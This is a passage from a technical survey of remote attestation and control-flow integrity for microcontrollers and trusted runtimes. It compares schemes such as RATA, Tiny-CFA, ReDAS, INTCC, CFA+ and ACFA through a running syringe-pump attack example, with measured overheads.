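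They did not build this version, and it would make the verifier's job harder. The report would show which routines could have run, but not whether or when they did. The verifier would have to make sure that no routine could do harm at any point in the function. An exploitable bug in one of them would again allow the attack on the pump's reading.

On microcontrollers with TrustZone, ISC-FLAT's dispatcher is another way to allow interrupts, although it leaves global variables exposed. On larger processors, SGX can authenticate the output of code run in an enclave, much as APEX does, but this hardware is too expensive for the smallest devices.

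### RATA: when the code last changed

Static attestation leaves a gap between when code is measured and when it runs. Malware on an electricity meter could falsify readings all month and restore the approved program just before the monthly check. An unpredictable schedule wouldn't help, because the malware can detect the incoming request. APEX closes this gap for one piece of code, from the start of its run until the report is complete. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) describes RATA, which covers the whole program memory over any length of time.

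Frequent self-measurement takes too much processor time to be a practical alternative. If the fastest malware needs a million cycles to install itself, do its work and disappear, the device must start each measurement within a million cycles of finishing the last one to be sure of catching it. VRASED needs 3.6 million cycles to measure 4 kilobytes, which would leave less than 22 per cent of the processor's time for the device's real work.

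RATA instead uses hardware to detect every write to program memory. On a device with a secure clock, it stores the time of the latest write where software can't modify it. VRASED's report covers this stored time. The verifier compares it with the time of the last update it authorised, and any later write is suspicious.

Most small devices have no secure clock, so another version of RATA uses the verifier's challenges to mark time. When the device receives its first challenge after a change to program memory, the hardware copies that challenge into the record.

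| Day | What happens | Record in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The verifier sends challenge *c1* after installing the program | *c1* |
| Tuesday | The verifier sends *c2*, and nothing has changed | *c1* |
| Wednesday | Malware replaces the program, then restores it | No report |
| Thursday | The verifier sends *c3* | *c3* |

On Thursday, the program's contents are correct, but the record shows that something changed them after Tuesday's check. The malware can withhold Thursday's report, but Friday's will still contain *c3* instead of *c1*. The device must also check that each challenge really comes from the verifier. Otherwise, the malware could resend *c1* to the device and restore the old record.

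Restarting the device also updates the record, which exposes an attacker who reprograms the chip by cable. But the verifier can't distinguish a harmless restart from a change to the program using the record alone. RATA doesn't cover the physical memory swapping that ATRIUM addresses. It also doesn't detect code reuse or data-only attacks, because these don't write to program memory.

RATA also makes attestation faster. If the verifier has already checked the program, the device only needs to attest the 32-byte record to show that nothing has changed since. This takes about a tenth as long as attesting 4 kilobytes, so a pump could respond to its alarm button much sooner.

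The record also helps with checking groups of devices, where malware might be moving from one device to another to avoid detection. Suppose one pump's program hasn't changed since 9:00 and another's hasn't changed since 9:20, and the hospital requests their reports at 10:00 and 10:05. Both pumps had the right program from 9:20 to 10:00, so the malware couldn't have been in either pump's program memory during that time. This works even if the pumps' clocks disagree or the pumps have no clocks.

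### Tiny-CFA: adding the path to the proof

A proof of execution doesn't show that the code is correct. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues leave bugs in the attested program out of APEX's scope, and suggest that the verifier look for them before deployment. APEX's formal proof covers the monitor and the attestation routine, not the program they attest.

*Tiny-CFA* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik, 2020) shows how an attacker could obtain a valid proof of a dangerous run. In its example, a simplified drug-pump program checks that the dose is below 10 before injecting it. Another function copies a doctor's commands into an array with room for five. An attacker sends a longer list, and the sixth entry overwrites the function's return address with the address just after the safety check. The pump then injects an unchecked dose. EXEC is still 1 because every instruction was in the approved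 code and nothing interrupted the run.

Tiny-CFA detects this attack without any hardware beyond APEX. A tool inserts instructions that write a control-flow log into the output range. The proof of execution covers that range, including the log, so the verifier can see the return to the wrong address.

The difficulty is that the program can write to its own output, so a hijacked program could try to erase the evidence. Tiny-CFA prevents this in several ways:

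- Like BLAST, it reserves a processor register that points to the next free place in the log, and stops the program after any write that lands in the log. The log grows downwards from the top of the output range, while the program's ordinary output grows upwards from the bottom.
- The program also stops if the log fills the output range. Otherwise, an attacker could keep adding entries until the pointer wrapped around to the beginning.
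- Software outside the attested code sets the pointer to its starting position, and the attested code only checks it. An attacker who jumps out of the code to reset the pointer clears EXEC.

An attacker could also jump past one of the inserted checks, but the log would already contain the destination of that jump. Like OAT, Tiny-CFA doesn't log jumps whose destination is fixed. Like RAP-Track, it logs the condition of a predictable loop only once, because a one-second delay loop would otherwise produce millions of entries.

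The researchers tested one pass through the main loop of three programs on the MSP430.

| Measurement | Syringe pump | Fire sensor | Ultrasonic distance sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code size | 218 → 416 bytes | 434 → 790 bytes | 238 → 442 bytes |
| Processor cycles | 159,644 → 162,218 | 20,919 → 31,818 | 2,799 → 3,027 |
| Increase in running time | 1.6% | 52% | 8% |
| Control-flow log | 400 bytes | 2,068 bytes | 30 bytes |

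The code nearly doubled in size, but these programs are so small that this added only a few hundred bytes. The treatment of delay loops helps keep the running time low, so the pump's 1.6 per cent is a poor guide for a program that computes constantly. The size of the fire sensor's log is a more serious limitation. After a single pass through the main loop, the log would take up half of a 4-kilobyte data memory.

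### What the hardware costs

Adding these designs to a chip takes relatively little circuitry.

| Design | Compared with | Extra lookup tables | Extra registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRASED | Unmodified MSP430 | 122 | 37 |
| APEX, including VRASED | Unmodified MSP430 | 302 | 44 |
| Tiny-CFA, including APEX | Unmodified MSP430 | 302 | 44 |
| RATA with a clock | MSP430 with VRASED | 13 | 4 |
| RATA without a clock | MSP430 with VRASED | 57 | 27 |

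APEX increases the MSP430 core's lookup tables by about 16 per cent and its registers by 6 per cent. The RATA figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* gives a much smaller overhead for VRASED itself, at 13 lookup tables and 6 registers. Performing attestation entirely in hardware is faster but adds much more hardware to the core. Sancus, which does this, attests 4 kilobytes in 1.3 million cycles, compared with VRASED's 3.6 million, but adds about 12 times as many lookup tables and 22 times as many registers.

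Memory may be a greater obstacle than circuitry. VRASED needs 4.5 kilobytes of read-only memory, almost all of it for the HMAC code, and reserves 2,332 bytes of data memory for the attestation routine. That is 3.5 per cent of the chip's address space, but more than half the data memory of a chip with 4 kilobytes. A device can avoid reserving this memory by computing a second HMAC with a dummy key, which overwrites any traces of the real one. This doubles the time needed to attest 4 kilobytes to 0.9 seconds, and the chip must erase its memory whenever it starts.

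All the prototypes ran on programmable chips. Existing devices can't use the monitor because a manufacturer would have to build it into a new microcontroller. Later research prototypes can reuse the design more easily. *CASU* (2022) uses VRASED to authenticate software updates before installing them, and *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* uses VRASED's routines to authenticate both the device's reports and the verifier's replies.

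## Attesting properties through trusted language runtimes

A control-flow log or a proof of execution leaves the verifier to decide whether the program behaved properly, which is often the hardest part for anything larger than a pump's firmware. Another approach moves that decision to the prover. The verifier uses an ordinary hash to identify a trusted intermediary, such as a language runtime. The intermediary checks the program and reports a short conclusion, for example that the program never sends out a false network address.

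This idea is 12 years older than C-FLAT. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) argued that verifiers want to know how a program behaves, but a hash only identifies the program. Hashes also become unmanageable when software changes often. Ten optional patches give 1,024 (2^10) possible versions of a program, and each type of processor needs its own set.

### A virtual machine that checks network messages

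Haldar and colleagues built TrustedVM, a modified Java virtual machine. Java programs consist of bytecode, instructions that the virtual machine carries out. Bytecode is easier to analyse than machine code because it keeps information about types and classes. The virtual machine also controls every step of the program, so it can monitor the program's state and inputs.

A verifier could ask TrustedVM to confirm that a program's networking class extends an approved one that can't open arbitrary connections. The verifier could also send its own analysis code for TrustedVM to run. Haldar and colleagues suggested checking information flow to show that a program doesn't leak confidential results, but left this to future work.

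Their main example was a simplified version of Gnutella, a file-sharing network without a central server. Its members announce their addresses in "pong" messages and answer searches with "query hits", which state where to find a file. Nobody checks these messages, so an attacker can answer thousands of searches with a victim's address and flood the victim with download requests. TrustedVM prevents such lies from going unnoticed:

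1. The operating system signs a hash of the virtual machine and its standard libraries. Without the libraries, an attacker could substitute a weaker version of Java's security manager.
2. The verifier sends the client a protocol watcher, a small bytecode program that contains the rules.
3. TrustedVM's modified networking class passes each outgoing message to the watcher.
4. The watcher checks the message and informs the verifier of the result over a secure connection.

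Suppose the client's address is 10.0.0.5.

| Outgoing message | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: "I am at 10.0.0.5" | Is this the client's address? | Passes |
| Pong: "I am at 10.0.0.9" | Is this the client's address? | Fails |
| Query hit for a file the client doesn't have | Does the file exist here? | Fails |
| Query hit for an empty file with the right name | Does the file exist here? | Passes |

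The last row shows how narrow such a property can be. But the same watcher works with any client program that runs on TrustedVM, and a software update doesn't require a new hash.

Exchanging 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the watcher. Network delays accounted for most of that time, so the test is weak evidence of how more demanding checks would perform. The prototype didn't cover messages forwarded through several peers. It also had no security chip, so its chain of certificates began with the operating system.

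In a second example, the verifier was the server of GIMPS, a volunteer project that searches for very large prime numbers. The server tested each client's speed and the accuracy of its sine and cosine functions, then used the results to choose suitable work for it. These tests show that a machine can calculate correctly, but not that it did so for the work it returned.

In both examples, the verifier distrusts the person who runs or wrote the client. C-FLAT is instead designed for a benign program that receives malicious input, so Abera and colleagues object that attesting policies at the level of Java bytecode misses control-flow attacks on the underlying machine code.

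### Certificates that hide the configuration

In property-based attestation, before anyone runs the software, an independent organisation examines a configuration, meaning a particular combination of system software, and certifies that it has a property such as strict separation between processes. The prover then shows that it has a certified configuration without revealing which one.

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble wanted to prevent companies from using attestation to shut out competitors. If a film distributor accepts only the hashes of a few mainstream systems, it excludes Linux users however secure their machines are. Hashes also reveal to an attacker exactly which software to target. Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM (2004) similarly proposed in *Property Attestation* that a trusted proxy receive the hashes and pass on only the properties.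 They acknowledged that plain hashes work well enough for a company whose machines have only a few configurations.

Chen, Landfermann and colleagues (2006), in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, replaced the proxy with cryptography:

1. The certificate issuer signs pairs that each consist of a configuration, *cs*, and a property. After that, it can stay offline.
2. The verifier sends the prover a nonce. The prover's TPM chooses a random number *r*, computes the commitment below and signs it together with the nonce.
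3. The prover gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the issuer's signature on the requested property and on the same *cs* that the commitment contains.

`C = g^cs · h^r mod P`

The numbers *g*, *h* and *P* are public. Because *r* is random, *C* reveals nothing about *cs*. Chen and colleagues proved the protocol secure under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Revocation is harder than with ordinary certificates, because the verifier never sees the certificate it would need to reject. Chen and colleagues therefore have the prover show that its configuration is not on a list of revoked ones. The prover chooses one random number *β* and, for each revoked configuration *cs_j*, computes a value that simplifies to:

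`D_j = g^((cs_j − cs) · β) mod P`

If the two configurations are the same, the exponent is 0 and *D_j* is 1, so the verifier rejects the prover. With *P* = 23, *g* = 2, *cs* = 4 and *β* = 2, a revoked configuration of 4 gives 2^0 = 1. A revoked configuration of 7 gives 2^6 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. Real systems use much larger numbers, and the prover must also prove that it computed *D_j* honestly.

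The work grows with the length of the list. Chen and colleagues let the prover and verifier negotiate the list, but a powerful verifier could undo the protocol's intended protection by insisting on listing every Linux configuration, or by listing configurations one at a time until the prover failed.

The meaning of the certificate is also uncertain. Sadeghi and Stüble define a property as an aspect of a platform's behaviour with respect to some requirement, but leave open how to evaluate properties. They admit that even content providers couldn't formally specify the properties they would demand. Chen and colleagues expect issuers to be liable only for intentional misbehaviour, not for weaknesses they overlook, as is common in security testing. The certificate refers to the configuration at start-up, so a platform that an attacker later hijacks can still present a valid certificate.

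### ReDAS: checking properties at system calls

Kil's *Mechanisms for Protecting Software Integrity in Networked Systems* describes ReDAS, which checks properties while a program runs. ReDAS uses a Linux kernel module as the intermediary instead of a language runtime, so it works with ordinary C programs.

ReDAS checks two kinds of property. Structural constraints follow from how compilers arrange memory. For instance, a return address must point to the instruction immediately after a call. Data invariants are patterns in global variables that held throughout a set of training runs, such as two variables being equal.

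1. When the program makes a system call, the kernel module pauses it and checks the stack and the relevant global variables. It relies on the C library to check dynamically allocated memory when the program requests or releases some.
2. If a check fails, the module records the program's name, the broken rule and the current instruction. It adds a hash of this record to a TPM register.
3. The program continues.
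4. When a verifier asks, the TPM signs the register's value and a nonce. If ReDAS has found no violations, the register still has its default value.

Software can't reset this register without restarting the machine, so an attacker who later takes over the kernel can't erase violations already recorded. The attacker could still stop ReDAS from recording new ones.

If the pump's `steps` were a global variable that never exceeded 10 in training, ReDAS would detect an attack that set it to 300, but it would also raise a false alarm for a legitimate dose of 12 steps. Changing `auth` from 0 to 1 would not violate any invariant if both values had occurred in training.

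Kil tried to reduce false alarms through extensive training. For the web server ghttpd, 70 scenarios with varying settings produced 13,000 sessions, which covered 87 per cent of the source code. The remaining code was for other operating systems. But running every line doesn't exercise every path or combination of values.

ReDAS raised no false alarms on nine programs, although the test cases for two of them largely repeated the training. It detected all ten attacks that Kil tried, nine of which broke structural constraints. The tenth changed a global variable, and Kil had to write it because no suitable public exploit was available, so the evidence for the data invariants is much weaker.

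ReDAS slowed the five programs that Kil timed by an average of 8 per cent. Checking only at system calls and a few other points keeps the slowdown low, but ReDAS can miss an attack that does its damage and restores the affected values between checks. Kil gives the example of an attack that reuses library code without making a system call.

### Attested WebAssembly runtimes

WebAssembly is a newer portable bytecode that runs in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access. Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues (2022) built *WaTZ*, a WebAssembly runtime for TrustZone, and added an attestation protocol because TrustZone has none. They formally verified the protocol, but not the whole runtime. Programs in WaTZ run at about half the speed of native code, roughly as fast as in WebAssembly runtimes outside TrustZone.

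*A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX* (2023) describes a runtime that combines a precomputed hash with optional data from the application, such as a public key, and has SGX sign the result. Including a key lets the verifier open an encrypted connection to the attested application. This addresses a problem Haldar and colleagues noted, in which a machine attests one program and then communicates through another.

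These attestation features identify code but, unlike TrustedVM, don't check a policy. The verifier still gains some assurance from knowing that the program runs as WebAssembly. The runtime keeps return addresses outside the memory the program can write to, so an overlong message couldn't send the pump's handler from block D back to block B. The message could still overwrite `auth` or redirect `reply`, because they are in ordinary program memory.

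In *TrustMee* (2026), the verifier runs WebAssembly programs in a sandbox. Each program contains the rules for checking evidence from a particular hardware platform. Haldar and colleagues instead sent the checking code to the prover.

### INTCC: committing to a trace

Attestation of a confidential virtual machine covers only its initial state, so operators normally forbid anyone from entering commands afterwards. This is inconvenient for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, because engineers watch the results and adjust settings as they go. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, describe a way to allow such work on private data.

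Suppose a hospital lets an AI company fine-tune a language model on patient records. The company must not see the records, and it doesn't want the hospital to see its methods. INTCC divides the protected environment into an untrusted controller and a runtime. The company's engineers can run any Python code in the controller. The records stay in the runtime, whose initial state the hardware attests. When the engineers' code works with the records, it handles only random identifiers, and the runtime performs the operations.

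The runtime gives each piece of data one of five sensitivity labels, from H for raw data to L for data that may leave. The result of an operation inherits the most sensitive label among its inputs. Only approved functions can lower a label, for example by removing names or adding random noise. If an engineer tries to print a raw record, the runtime returns only an identifier or refuses.

For each operation, the runtime records its name, its input and output labels, whether it used an approved function, whether data left the runtime and whether the policy allowed it. At the end of the task, it hashes this trace:

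`C = SHA256(trace)`

The runtime places *C* in the AMD SEV-SNP attestation report and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the trace matches *C* and follows the policy. The hospital checks the report and the proof without seeing the trace. ZEKRA uses a similar proof for individual jumps, but INTCC's trace records library operations, such as a model update.

The company can also hash its own record of the session and compare the result with *C*. In one test, a malicious cloud provider dropped the calls that update the model to save computing time, and the mismatched hashes revealed the omission. INTCC also blocked every attempt to print raw data, save it to a file or send it over the network.

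Bing and colleagues measured the slowdown on a server with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Pythia-6.9B on 1,000 examples | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 examples | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 10,000 examples | 0.81% |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 10,000 examples | 0.75% |
| Data analysis with Pandas | 6.3% |
| Data analysis with Dask | 11.2% |
| Data analysis with DuckDB | 16.6% |

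The baseline is the same work in an ordinary confidential container, so these figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself. Each proof took about nine seconds regardless of the type of work, which helps explain why longer jobs slow down proportionally less. INTCC added 27.7 seconds to one fine-tuning job, of which 9.3 were for the proof and 18.3 for passing operations between the two parts. Bing and colleagues consider the proofs too slow for frequent audits.

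A valid proof shows that the runtime called an approved function, but not that the function worked. In a test on 5,000 text samples, the function for removing identifying details missed about 4 per cent of those details, including 14 per cent of references to times. Its output still gets the label L, so the hospital could receive a valid proof for a session that leaked identifying details. INTCC also doesn't prevent covert channels, so the company might infer secrets from, say, how long an operation takes.

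### A larger body of trusted code

These schemes replace a long record of low-level events with a short conclusion that a person can understand, but the verifier has to trust everything that helps produce that conclusion.

| Scheme | What the verifier learns | What must work correctly, besides the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| TrustedVM | Outgoing messages follow the rules | The operating system, Java virtual machine, its libraries and the watcher |
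| Property certificates | The configuration has a property | The issuer's evaluation and the system that measures the configuration |
| ReDAS | No rule was broken at the points checked | The kernel, the rules and the C library's memory checks |
| INTCC | The recorded operations follow the policy | The guest operating system, the runtime, its computing libraries and the approved functions |

Language runtimes are especially exposed because they do much of their work in native code, which is machine code that the bytecode's safety rules don't cover. If a native library in TrustedVM had a memory bug, a hijacked client might send packets directly through the operating system, bypassing the watcher. A faulty just-in-time compiler could have the same effect by generating machine code that leaves out a check that the bytecode contains.

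In INTCC, engineers choose the inputs to complex numerical libraries inside the runtime, which appear to share a process with the code that assigns labels and records the trace. An engineer might exploit a memory bug in one of these libraries to change a record's label from H to L, export the record and write a harmless entry in the trace. The runtime's launch hash would still be correct, the false trace would match *C*, and the zero-knowledge proof would be valid. The hospital could not detect the attack from this evidence, just as the server could not tell from a correct hash that the syringe pump had been hijacked.

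Relying on a trusted runtime is still worthwhile when the main threat is a dishonest application and the runtime is small enough to examine thoroughly. A single well-tested runtime can also serve many applications, so the work of examining it need not be repeated for each one. ReDAS reduces the risk in another way, by keeping most of its checks in the kernel, outside the program an attacker is likely to hijack first.

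Control-flow attestation of the runtime could expose some hijacks, but a complete log would contain the large volume of evidence that these schemes avoid. Recording only the code that assigns labels would shorten the log, but a hijacked library in the same process could overwrite the labels directly, and the recorded path would still look normal.

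## Attestation compared with control-flow integrity enforcement

A processor that can record a bad jump could block it instead. Control-flow integrity (CFI) does this by checking jumps on the device and stopping the program when one breaks the policy. If an attacker makes the pump's handler return from block D to block B, attestation lets the hospital's server detect the bad return afterwards, while CFI stops the program before the motor turns and doesn't need a server.

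CFI starts from the same kind of CFG as a verifier's replay and has the same imprecision. In its original form, CFI adds a check before each indirect jump, call or return to compare the destination with those the graph permits. Chip makers have since built simpler versions of these checks into their processors.

### Shadow stacks and landing pads

A shadow stack protects return addresses. At each call, the processor saves the return address twice, once on the ordinary stack and once on the shadow stack, which ordinary write instructions can't change. When the function returns, the processor compares the two copies and raises a fault if they differ. The overlong message to the pump can overwrite only the copy on the ordinary stack.

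Landing pads protect indirect jumps and calls. The compiler puts a marker instruction at every place where such a jump may land, and the processor raises a fault if it lands anywhere else. This stops an attacker from jumping into the middle of a function, where most useful gadgets begin.

| Feature | What it protects | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Intel CET | Returns, indirect jumps and indirect calls | A shadow stack and landing pads |
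| Arm Pointer Authentication | Mainly return addresses, but also other pointers | A cryptographic code stored inside the pointer |
| Arm Branch Target Identification (BTI) | Indirect jumps and indirect calls | Landing pads, with different markers for jumps and calls |

With Pointer Authentication, the processor computes a short authentication code from the return address and a secret key when a function starts, and stores it in the unused upper bits of the 64-bit address. It checks this code before the function returns. An attacker who overwrites the address doesn't know the key, so the new address will almost certainly carry the wrong code. SULFUR uses Pointer Authentication and BTI to protect its kernel.

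Control-flow integrity checks slow a program much less than recording its path for attestation does. *On Bridging the Gap between Control Flow Integrity and Attestation Schemes* (Ammar, Abdelraoof and Vlasceanu, 2024) cites research in which signing return addresses slowed programs by 3 per cent on average and 17 per cent in extreme cases. The attestation schemes BLAST and ReCFA had average overheads of 67 and 42 per cent respectively, although on different programs and machines.

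### Where enforcement fails

Landing pads are a coarse check, because an indirect call may land on the pad of any function. In the pump's settings menu, an attacker can still redirect the pointer `action` to `move_plunger`, which has a landing pad because the program legitimately calls it through another pointer. Conti, Crane and colleagues report in *Losing Control* that earlier research found attackers can still perform arbitrary computation under such coarse policies, because the policies permit jumps that the original program never makes.

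The stricter checks also have gaps. The 2025 review by Ammar and colleagues lists several attacks on them:

- CHOP gets around shadow stacks, including hardware ones, by manipulating how a program unwinds its stack after an error.
- PACMAN defeats Pointer Authentication on Apple's M1 chip by exploiting speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it needs them.
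- Page-oriented programming bypassed FineIBT, a stricter form of Intel's landing pads, in the Linux kernel. It did so by breaking the assumption that nobody can modify code in memory.

CFI is also less widespread on Android than its long history suggests. *SoK: On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024) examined more than 77,000 files from 33 Android system images. Depending on the type of CFI, up to 94 per cent of the programs and 93 per cent of the libraries lacked protection. Every program analysed relied on at least one unprotected library, which an attacker could target instead. On two Windows builds, by contrast, only 2.63 per cent of files lacked protection.

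### Control-flow bending

Some attacks would get past CFI even if its CFG were perfect. *Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) studied fully precise static CFI, the strictest fixed policy that doesn't break the program. Such a policy checks each jump separately and keeps no record of earlier jumps. An attacker can therefore divert the program onto a path that no normal run would take, even though the CFG allows every edge on it.

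One example is the hijacked return from the pump's log function. The CFG lets the function return to either branch of the handler, so after a refusal the attacker can redirect the return to the accepting branch and get the dose. C-FLAT detects this by matching returns to calls.

A shadow stack blocks this attack because it records the return address of each call, so the function can return only to the branch that called it. When Carlini and colleagues added shadow stacks to CFI, attackers lost the ability to run arbitrary code in three of six cases. Shadow stacks can't stop an attacker who changes the program's path by modifying a variable such as `auth`, because every return still goes to its proper caller.

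| Attack on the pump | Landing pads alone | Precise static CFG | Precise CFG and shadow stack | Full path log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block D returns to block B | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Shows an illegal edge |
| The log function returns to the wrong branch | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Shows a return that doesn't match its call |
| `action` points to `move_plunger` | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Shows an illegal edge, if the verifier's CFG is precise |
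| `auth` changes from false to true | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Shows the accepting branch, but the verifier must know that the login failed |
| `reply` points to a secret key | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Shows nothing unusual |

Attestation clearly improves on the strictest of these policies only in the fourth row, and only if the verifier has information that the program's CFG doesn't contain. In a small example, C-FLAT detected a wrong dose because the verifier had information on how much fluid the pump should have dispensed. For more complex programs, Ammar and colleagues note that nobody has yet properly evaluated whether verifiers can recognise control-flow bending in a log.

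### Is it enough to attest that CFI is on?

The two approaches also differ in what they need and when they act.

| | CFI | Control-flow attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Usually at the bad jump | After the verifier has received and checked the evidence |
| Trusted parts | The checks and their policy, and usually the kernel and W⊕X | The root of trust, the verifier and, in some schemes, the kernel |
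| Network | Not needed | Needed to deliver the evidence |
| Attacks covered | Jumps that break the local policy | Any attack that changes the recorded path, if the verifier can recognise it |
| Result | The program stops | Someone else has signed evidence of what happened |

The case for enforcement is strongest when harm is quick and irreversible. For example, attestation may produce a signed record of an overdose, but only after the patient has received it. CFI also doesn't require storing and sending a log, or building a server to interpret it.

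The main argument for attestation is that people outside the device need evidence of how it ran. A hospital may have to decide whether to trust a reading from a pump that another company maintains, and a local check gives it no such evidence. A path log can also expose programming mistakes that don't involve memory corruption. If a programmer forgot to test `auth`, the faulty path would be part of the CFG and CFI would allow it. Finally, Ammar and colleagues warn that abruptly ending a program, as CFI may do, can disrupt critical operations. For example, it might interrupt an infusion that a patient depends on.

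A compromise would be to attest that CFI is enforced. The pump would send an ordinary hash showing that its program contains CFI checks and that its system software turns on the processor's protections. This evidence would be equally short however long the program ran.

The 2025 review concludes that this would not make control-flow attestation unnecessary. A statement that the program followed a CFI policy can't reveal anything the policy fails to detect, whereas a full log can reveal control-flow bending and logic errors and help to find an attack's cause. The hash also shows only that the checks were present when the prover measured them, not whether an attacker later bypassed them.

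But this answer depends on the verifier making good use of the log. Many verifiers only compare it with a CFG or a shadow stack, and for them attested CFI would provide nearly the same assurance with much less overhead. Full path evidence is worth the extra overhead mainly when the verifier can check it against the expected behaviour, such as the ordered dose, or when someone will investigate the attack afterwards.

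### CFA+: enforcement with a small amount of evidence

The review also suggests combining the two approaches, and names CFA+ as a first step. Ammar, Abdelraoof and Vlasceanu designed CFA+ for ordinary C programs on Arm processors with BTI. It keeps no log during normal operation. The compiler reserves two processor registers and adds the following steps:

1. Every call that needs protection has a fixed 64-bit ID. Before the call, the program combines this ID with the first register, the state register, using XOR. This operation compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same ID again after the call cancels it out.
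2. A function XORs its return address with the state register before saving it on the stack, and reverses this before returning.
3. A function that the program can call through a pointer checks that the caller's ID is a permitted one. If it isn't, the function deliberately triggers a landing-pad fault.
4. Before a call to a shared library, the program copies the state register into the second register. It compares the two afterwards to make sure the library returned to the right place.
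5. If a fault occurs, the kernel records both registers and the address of the current instruction, and can stop the program. A TPM protects this record.

Suppose the pump's main loop calls the handler with ID 5. The refusing branch calls the log function with ID 9, and the accepting branch calls it with ID 3.

| Moment | State register in an honest refusal | State register after a bent return |
|---|---|---|
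| In the handler | 5 | 5 |
| In the log function | 5 XOR 9 = 12 | 5 XOR 9 = 12 |
| After the log function returns | 12 XOR 9 = 5 | 12 XOR 3 = 15 |

The bent return lands in the accepting branch, which applies the wrong ID. When the handler ends, it uses 15 instead of 5 to recover its return address, so it gets the wrong address, which will probably cause a fault.

A verifier can also request the registers at any time. It uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, to find a chain of calls that would produce the reported state. The verifier then checks that the current instruction belongs to a function in that chain. The largest test program, the compiler gcc, has about 2^59 possible chains, so a random wrong value has about a 3 per cent chance (2^59 divided by 2^64) of matching one of them, before the verifier checks the current instruction.

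CFA+ needs so little evidence because its state register describes only the calls in progress. The IDs of completed calls cancel out, and the register never records branches or loop counts. If an attacker changes `auth`, the handler follows the accepting branch through ordinary calls, and the register holds a valid value. CFA+ can therefore catch bends that mismatch calls and returns, much as a shadow stack does, but not bends made by corrupting decision variables. Its threat model excludes data-only attacks and assumes that the kernel is trusted.

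| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average increase in running time, all tests | 1.5% |
| Average for SPEC CPU2006 | 2.2% |
| Web server nginx | 2.7% |
| Slowest program | 4.6% |
| Average increase in program size | 22% |
| Largest increase in program size | 48% |
| Time to verify a report | Under a second for most programs, up to 80 seconds for gcc |

All the running times come from an emulator, because the only commercial machines with BTI that Ammar, Abdelraoof and Vlasceanu knew of at the time were recent Apple computers, and Linux didn't yet support the feature on them. They expect real hardware to be faster, but nobody can confirm the 1.5 per cent figure from these tests. CFA+ also stopped an exploit of a real nginx bug.

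Part of the CFA+ design is uncertain because sources disagree on whether BTI checks returns. *On Bridging the Gap* describes BTI as checking them on larger Arm processors, whereas the 2025 review lists it as a defence for jumps and calls only. If the review is right, CFA+ would have to replace each return with an equivalent indirect jump, as its proposed design for microcontrollers already does.

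### Making sure the evidence arrives

CFI can act without the attacker's cooperation, but ordinary attestation needs that cooperation to deliver its evidence. For example, malware on a hospital's pump can block the log from being sent. The missing log would make the hospital suspicious, but the hospital wouldn't have the record it needs to find the bug.

Runtime auditing guarantees delivery as long as the network eventually works. Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2023), in *ACFA*, introduced it with extra hardware for the MSP430 microcontroller:

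1. The hardware records the program's jumps in memory that no software can modify.
2. An interrupt that software can't disable starts the trusted code when a timer expires, the log fills up, the attested operation ends or the chip restarts.
3. The trusted code uses VRASED to authenticate the program and the log, sends the report and waits. If no reply arrives, it sends the report again.
4. The verifier checks the report and sends an authenticated reply. If it approves, the program continues where it stopped.
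5. If the verifier finds an attack, the trusted code carries out a repair, such as installing an update, erasing memory or shutting the device down. It then attests the result.

Restarting the chip doesn't help the malware, because the trusted code always runs first. But an attacker who blocks the network can keep the pump waiting forever. ACFA's strict version allows this because it puts the integrity of the software above availability. The ACFA paper also describes an alternative that resumes the program or starts the repair after a time limit. Resuming would keep an infusion going through a network failure, but it would also let malware continue.

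*TRACES* (Caulfield, Neto and colleagues, 2024) achieved the same guarantee on an existing Arm Cortex-M33 chip. It records jumps with inserted code and uses TrustZone to protect the log, the timer and the trusted code. It keeps the current report in memory that survives a restart. In one test, a planted bug let an attacker trap a sensor program in an endless loop. The verifier found the illegal return address in the log and started the repair.

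Eight small test programs normally ran for 0.2 to 1.2 milliseconds. With TRACES, the whole exchange took 12.5 to 268 milliseconds longer, mostly due to sending the log. In these tests, each program finished before its only report was sent. A smaller log would interrupt the program more often.

Frequent interruptions limit how long a program can misbehave, since it can do so only between reports. The TRACES prototype sets its timer to five seconds, so a hijacked pump could run its motor for up to five seconds unless the log filled up first. Auditing ensures that the hospital eventually learns about the extra dose, but CFI might have prevented it.

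### Running the program while the log is sent

Waiting for the verifier leaves the processor idle. In March 2026, *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* presented CARAMEL, a modification of ACFA that lets the program continue during the wait. CARAMEL divides the log in half. When the first half is full, the trusted code authenticates it and the program resumes, filling the second half while separate hardware sends the first. This hardware has its own serial connection, which malware can't reconfigure. The program waits only if both halves are full and the verifier hasn't replied.

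The tests used a syringe pump, two sensors and a small rover, with a round-trip network delay of 100 milliseconds. The baseline was attestation without guaranteed delivery.

| Design | Memory for the log | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|
| ACFA | 2 KB | 48.9–70.9% |
| CARAMEL | 2 KB | 24.8–41.3% |
| CARAMEL | 4 KB | 15.5–22.6% |

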